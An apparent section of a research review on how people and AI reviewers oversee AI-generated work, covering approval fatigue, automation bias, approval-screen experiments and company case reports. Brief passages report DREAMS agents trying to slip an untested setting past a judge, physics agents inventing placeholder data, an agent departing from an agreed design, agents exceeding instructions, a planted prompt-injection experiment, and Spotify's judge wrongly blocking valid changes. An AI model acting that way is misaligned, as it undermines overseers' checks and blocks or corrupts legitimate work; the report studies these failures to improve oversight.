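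*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. It uses the company's internal records, which cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
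| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11% to about 32%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to about 21%, although the number with one rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

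It is unclear whether AI review made people less careful. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. This suggests the volume of work was the main problem. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers reverse a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and a careless approval lets through faults that nobody has noticed yet.

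Heavy users of AI may account for much of the unreviewed work. In open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%.

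The evidence on how much work each review takes is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, although AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

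### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias can affect experts who are paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. An AI supervisor's mistaken "pass" could mislead a researcher in the same way.

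Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

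Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They probably reject some of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

Anthropic tested attention more directly. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and changed the text of one permission request per session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

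The decline fits approval fatigue, but about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even at the start, so asking less often would not be enough. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check by a model.

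That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check let through (5%) and 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If either the check or a tester could have stopped a command, 110 would have escaped instead of 116. In the escape formula, this gives a ρ of about 0.09, but that low value is weak evidence of independence because the testers caught so little that ρ couldn't have been higher than about 0.14. A person who barely reviews the commands adds almost nothing to a good supervisor, whatever the correlation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

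Faced with so many requests, about 62% of users have at some point disabled the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in that script.

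Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching for trouble. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This can be a sensible use of attention, but it catches only mistakes that look wrong while the agent is running, and October's folder would not have looked wrong.

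### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

One possible remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own judgement first, which avoids the kind of primed check that nurses usually did. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), compared several ways of combining doctors with AI, including these:

- **AI first:** the doctor sees the AI's advice along with the case.
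- **Person first:** the doctor records a judgement, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision.
- **Second person:** the doctor records a judgement and never sees the advice. If the AI disagrees, another doctor decides, without contact with the first.

The paper gives formulas for the expected accuracy of each. Let p be the accuracy of a person working alone, m the accuracy of the machine, and r the share of disagreements that a person settles correctly after seeing the machine's advice. The chance that exactly one of the two is right is d = p(1 − m) + m(1 − p). Then:

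Person first = pm + dr

Second person = pm + dp

The two methods differ only in who settles disagreements. The second-person method is better whenever p is greater than r, that is, when a fresh colleague is right more often than someone weighing the machine's opinion against their own. For example, with p = 0.75 and m = 0.80, d is 0.35 and the second-person method is right 86% of the time. The person-first method is right 81% of the time if r is 0.6, and 88% if r is 0.8.

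The second-person method can also take less work. If each case has only two possible answers, it needs about 135 human judgements per 100 cases in this example, compared with 200 for the person-first method. But the formulas assume that the doctors and the machine make independent errors, so both methods will probably do worse than the formulas predict.

Cabitza and colleagues ran four studies with medical staff. The second-person method was the most accurate for knee scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), and the AI-first method was the most accurate for heart tracings (82%). The person-first method was not the most accurate in any study, so having the person judge first has less support than one might expect, unless somebody else settles the disagreements.

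The radiologists in the knee-scan study worked only with the AI-first and person-first methods, so the second-person result probably comes from combining judgements they had already recorded. If so, nobody knew a colleague might check their work, and the study could not have detected the loss of effort seen among the less experienced nurses. The tasks were also diagnoses, which require more judgement than comparing a learning rate with a brief. In the training run, the researcher could record a reading of the two or three most expensive settings before seeing the supervisor's verdict, and send any disagreement to a colleague.

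### People working with a critic model

In 2024, OpenAI published an early experiment on a person and an AI reviewer working together. It trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

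The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they improved the review's precision but not its recall. The researcher in the training run had the same effect.

Later work suggests that adding a person does not always help. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In Anthropic's test, people added almost nothing to what the automatic check caught. Having people filter the flags can also do harm if they dismiss correct ones, as in the false-alarm calculation.

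### What the reviewer needs to see

A better approval screen can help people catch more problems. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from individual invoices several steps earlier.

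The researchers divided the volunteers among four screens. Each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
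| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect in plain words: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement was linked to the steps that supported it, but the volunteer had to decide whether the effect broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was a reduction of 8 percentage points, with an interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

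The unsafe requests came from malicious instructions planted in the agent's material, but an honest mistake could produce the same file and the same request. The volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe. People who see one bad request in a hundred are likely to be less alert.

The paper cites an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

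Checking only the finished output may not be enough to catch an agent's mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on videos of fruit flies. One agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

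In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checks such work with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, someone who knows how flies walk can see in seconds that something went wrong earlier in the work.

A person checking the same plot can miss a smaller mistake. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so passing data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the plot still looks right, but the labels no longer match the movement. A deterministic check that compares a few known frames would catch this more reliably than a person looking at a curve.

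It isn't practical to show everything to the person who signs off. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They also warn against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong.

They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing clearly enough what it did, having control over its actions, and being able to step in before a failure spreads. The products they observed tended to provide approval buttons but neglect the reviewer's need to understand the system's abilities and see what it had done. Their evidence comes largely from one laboratory, so it illustrates how oversight fails but doesn't establish how often.

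### When a sign-off is informative

An approval is informative only if people approve sound work more often than flawed work. Suppose that 5% of requests are unsafe. With the short description in the experiment on approval screens, about 3.1% of approved requests would be unsafe, compared with about 1.5% with the best screen. If people approved 86.4% of unsafe requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and 97% of the rest, about 4.5% of approved requests would be unsafe, so an approval would give almost no information about the work.

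As with the nurses' signatures, a log of approvals can't distinguish these cases. A team can tell them apart by occasionally planting a known error on the approval page and counting how often people refuse it. Anthropic's test did this safely by changing only the text the tester saw, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The team should also count refusals of sound work.

A sign-off that asks for an actual value, as cockpit checklists do, is harder to approve without looking. If the page does not show that value, such as the date of the newest message in the training data, the reviewer has to open the files to find it. This check would have exposed October's folder even if the supervisor had passed it. It is practical at one gate before a three-day run, but not for hundreds of permission requests a day.

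The reviewer also needs the time and authority to refuse to sign off. Passi and Singh warn that people who lack this time and authority become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for those who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The researcher in the training run was partly in this position, having taken responsibility for an early-stopping setting that the page showed as passed.

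## Reports from working systems

Several companies and research groups have used parts of this workflow for real work. Their reports show which errors come up in practice, what reviews cost, and how people respond to a reviewer that is sometimes wrong. Almost none of the groups compared the workflow with the same work done without review, so their reports can't show how many errors the reviews prevented.

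### An AI shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money. For the second, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added required procedures and a manager, another model named Seymour Cash. Weeks with a negative profit margin then became rare.

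Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic describes procedures and checklists as a kind of institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Like the evidence column of a checklist, this procedure made the worker look up a value it would otherwise have guessed, without needing a second model.

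The manager set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Tracking only discounts and free items would therefore have made the manager look successful. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

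The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". They also missed the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes this overlap to both agents using the same underlying model. A third agent, which designed merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

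Anthropic made many other changes during the second phase, including using newer models, improving the prompts, and letting Claudius see what it had paid for each item. The staff also grew tired of pressing for deals. The credit given to procedures therefore rests on the judgement of people who watched the shop, not on a measured effect. Many of the shop's losses came from customers who deliberately talked it into bad deals, which is a different problem from honest error.

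### Research run by agents

In one research project, Claude Code ran most of an experiment on language models in about a day, with roughly two hours of a person's time. Claude designed the protocol, wrote the code and collected 400 responses. Eight sub-agents (separate sessions started for part of a job) then read the design and graded 50 responses each. A data fault affected 68% of the runs, but only one sub-agent reported it. If each run produced one of the 400 responses, 272 responses had the fault, and at least six sub-agents must have graded some of those responses.

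Seven of the sub-agents did not report that the data were faulty, perhaps because their task was to judge the responses. A majority vote would have discarded the one correct warning. The person caught the problem, and also noticed that Claude had written a grading script although the agreed design called for sub-agents.

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. A planning model assigns the work to other agents, and separate model judges review it. The agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the judges on Claude Opus 4.8.

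An agent must name the recorded result behind each number it takes from earlier work and give a reason for every setting. Software first confirms that the source exists and that the number matches. One judge then assesses each setting separately, and another assesses whether the settings make sense together. The calculation runs only if all the checks pass. At the end, another judge traces each reported number back through every calculation behind it.

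These rules mattered in a study of where carbon monoxide attaches to a platinum surface. The agents needed an energy cutoff high enough that raising it further would barely change the result. They had tested values up to 80 rydbergs (a unit of energy) without reaching that point, so the selection software gave no recommendation. The worker tried to register 80 anyway by entering a formula in the calculator that returned 80. A judge rejected this. The planning model then suggested multiplying by 1.0, and the judge rejected that too. The agents used 80 as a provisional value until a later judge told them to test it properly, and the longer test gave 95. A plain rule about sources stopped the attempts to register 80, even though they came close to deliberate evasion, which the workflow is not designed to handle.

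The judges also disagreed. One accepted an untested setting of 12 ångströms for the empty space above the surface, and another rejected the finished study because of that setting. A new test showed that 12 had been adequate, but the agents still repeated the final calculations at 10, which required the least computation of the settings that passed. Their answer was within 0.002 electronvolts of a human expert's.

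Wang and colleagues also ran the system without these checks, the closest thing to a control group in any of these reports. The unchecked version reached a nearly correct answer, although only 81% of its essential steps succeeded. A person who looked only at the final number would probably have approved it. The checks may have improved the intermediate steps more than the final answer, and the version with checks used about 13 times as many input tokens.

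In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor that instructed the worker and reviewed its code. The task was an analysis of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, using public data from the Large Hadron Collider. If the code failed, the supervisor read the error message and sent new instructions, up to five times. Both roles used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each of three stages 219 times and compared the output with a reference solution.

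| Reason for failure | Preparing the data | Separating signal from background | Sorting events into categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data weights set to zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Invented placeholder data | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong name for a data field | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty function call | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Code ran but did the wrong thing | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |
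| Success rate | 58% | 88% | 74% |

The researchers tested each stage separately. If failures in the three stages were independent, only about 38% of complete analyses would be correct.

Zero weights, missing files and wrong field names account for 86 of the 175 failures, and all three resemble the mistakes in the training run. Weights determine how much each event counts. A one-line test that they are not all zero would have caught the most common failure. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues attribute most of the data-preparation failures to missing information about the files' contents, and in later tests they gave the agent explicit file locations. The counts are approximate because another model sorted the failures into categories. The researchers did not run the worker without a supervisor, so the results don't show whether the supervisor helped.

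### Specialist reviewers at Cloudflare

The internet company Cloudflare reviews its employees' code with up to seven specialist models, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a coordinating model merges duplicate findings, drops doubtful ones and decides whether to approve the change. Under its fixed rubric, one critical finding blocks the change but a single warning does not. A human reviewer can override the decision by commenting "break glass". One specialist checks whether code follows Cloudflare's engineering rules, which the company has rewritten as structured statements, much like a standing checklist.

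Cloudflare first tried giving one model the code change and a general prompt, which produced vague suggestions and reports of errors that did not exist. It found that the most valuable instructions listed what each reviewer should not flag, such as theoretical risks or problems in unchanged code. In work by Asgari and colleagues, added checklist items similarly led a model to reject correct work.

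In 30 days, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes a total of 131,246 times and produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Some findings may be repeats, because the coordinator must list an unfixed problem again at each new review. Cloudflare is proudest that people overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes, but it doesn't report how many changes the system blocked or how many errors people found after approval. Because the rubric is designed to favour approval, the system may have blocked few changes, leaving little to override.

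Cloudflare's account contains a small error. It names the security reviewer as having the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its table the code-quality reviewer marked 6,460 of 74,898 findings as critical, or 8.6%.

The company acknowledges that its reviewers struggle with problems that aren't visible in the changed code. For example, they can flag a change to how one system communicates with others, but can't verify that all the others have been updated to match.

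### A supervisor that Spotify removed

Spotify uses an agent called Honk to make similar changes across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a model that compared each change with the original request after the deterministic checks had finished. It vetoed about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself after half of the vetoes, so about one session in eight remained blocked. Spotify had not yet tested how accurate the vetoes were.

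The vetoes from Spotify's judge turned out to include too many false alarms. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which two Spotify engineers said the judge was too rigid and had blocked valid changes. As the models improved, the company removed it and relied on verification steps in the prompts, along with builds and tests. The earlier figures could not have revealed the problem, because a worker that changes its code after a veto looks the same in the statistics whether the veto was right or wrong.

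Honk once took three months to produce 1,000 accepted changes and now takes ten days, so human review has become the bottleneck. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a 76% increase in changes to review across the company. In response, Spotify accepts safe changes automatically and reserves human review for the rest. The engineers at the conference also described letting the person who runs a large migration approve their own changes. This saves time and may reduce approval fatigue, but it removes the second approver that dual authorisation requires.

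### Reviewing the plan before the code

A developer's log on the blog Tech Trenches covers 17 code changes made with Claude Code. Before the worker wrote any code for a redesigned chat page, two sub-agents reviewed its plan, one for architecture and security and the other for coding conventions. They found eight problems, including a change to the page width that would have affected every user. A second review in a fresh context found four more. Fixing all twelve meant editing the plan instead of rewriting finished code.

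The developer still counted 32 corrections after the coding began. Early on, the worker built parts of the page from memory, using white button text where the design specified a dark colour and rounding the corners by 24 pixels instead of 8. The developer then required the worker to look up every component in the design file before building it, and estimates that this removed about 80% of the repeated fixes to the interface. As in Anthropic's shop, making the worker look up the right value helped before any reviewer was involved.

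Two reviewers also wrongly approved a page that hid the "copy" button from visitors who had not logged in, because those visitors had read-only access. The developer pointed out that copying text changes nothing on the server, so the button should stay. Checking against an expected value would not have settled this, because the rule itself was wrong.

According to the log, none of the 32 mistakes reached users, but the developer also read every change by hand, so the log doesn't show which mistakes the sub-agents would have missed on their own. The sub-agents were also all sessions of one model. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (Miranda, 2026) describes a setup in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each review every change and people make the final decision. It gives no error counts, so it can't show how much the second and third models add.

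### Small mistakes that passed, and one that did not

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine enough for quick approval. An AI reviewer marked the change as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer who proposed it fixed the error before the change went live and later said they would not have caught it alone.

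Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That suggests high precision, but engineers may not recognise every false alarm or bother to mark the ones they do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about a similar reviewer built on OpenAI's Codex, reports that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Anthropic sells the product, and its precision figure doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer missed.

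Another Anthropic post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. In March 2026, the company changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it discard reasoning again on every later turn, and users noticed that the agent had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after release.

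Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its reviewers access to more code. The rerun covered one bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms came with the correct finding.

The same post describes two intentional changes that were errors of judgement. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and it told the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The second change went through weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

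Companies can also disagree about what prevented an error. According to Rootly, which sells incident-management software, agents drive 93% of code changes at the software company Intercom, and 19% go through with no human reviewer. Downtime from faulty changes still fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. Intercom presented this as a success for AI review, whereas Rootly credits the safeguards around release. There was no comparison group, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures which explanation is right.

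### How often automations include a human gate

Most of these companies have engineers who can build and maintain gates. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines what people do with simpler tools. It covers 6,003 public templates that use a language model in n8n, a program that connects apps and online services into automatic sequences. The researchers traced whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email, and what stood in between.

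| Path from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through a human gate | 167 | 2.8% |
| Passes only through software logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Goes straight to the action | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model's path could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

About 3.9% of the templates that could reach an outside action had a human gate. That figure may be too high, because a template counted as human-gated if even one of its paths included a gate.

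In other ways, the figure may understate human control. Many outside actions are harmless, such as posting a summary to the owner's own chat channel, and don't need approval. One template has no formal approval step but saves its emails as drafts, so a person decides whether to send them. Public templates are also often tutorials that a company would adapt before use. Tang and colleagues studied the templates' designs, not how they ran in practice, so they can't show whether reviewers read what they approved.

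One of the gated templates sends a draft to a person by email or chat, publishes it if the person approves, and handles a rejection separately. It also covers a case that is easy to forget, passing the request to a manager if nobody answers in time. A gate without such a rule can hold up the work indefinitely, which gives its owner a reason to remove it.

### Cost, delay and the size of a step

At Cloudflare, a typical review costs 98 cents and takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Engineers there often used to wait hours for a first human response. The company keeps costs down by matching the review to the change. A spelling correction gets two models, at an average of 20 cents, while a large or security-related change gets the full set, at $1.68. The month's 131,246 reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $156,000 in total. Anthropic aims for a deeper review, which usually costs $15–25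 and takes about 20 minutes. These figures exclude the time people spend reading the findings.

Either price would be small compared with the cost of the training run. Three days on eight processors is 576 processor-hours, which would cost $1,152 at an assumed $2 an hour. A $25 review would pay for itself if it saved one run in 46.

Splitting the work into smaller steps requires more reviews but may let fewer errors through. Quilt points out that nobody has published how cost and escaped errors change with step size in a working system. It recommends that teams record the escaped-error rate for each step size and the number of review tokens used per accepted step.

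According to Anthropic's product figures, its reviewer finds an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 0.75 problems per 100 lines for the large changes and more than 1 for the small ones. The reviewer may miss a larger share of the problems in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code with fewer errors.

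A team could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning similar jobs to be split into large or small steps, then counting the errors found later. It would also need to plant errors to estimate how many mistakes go unnoticed.
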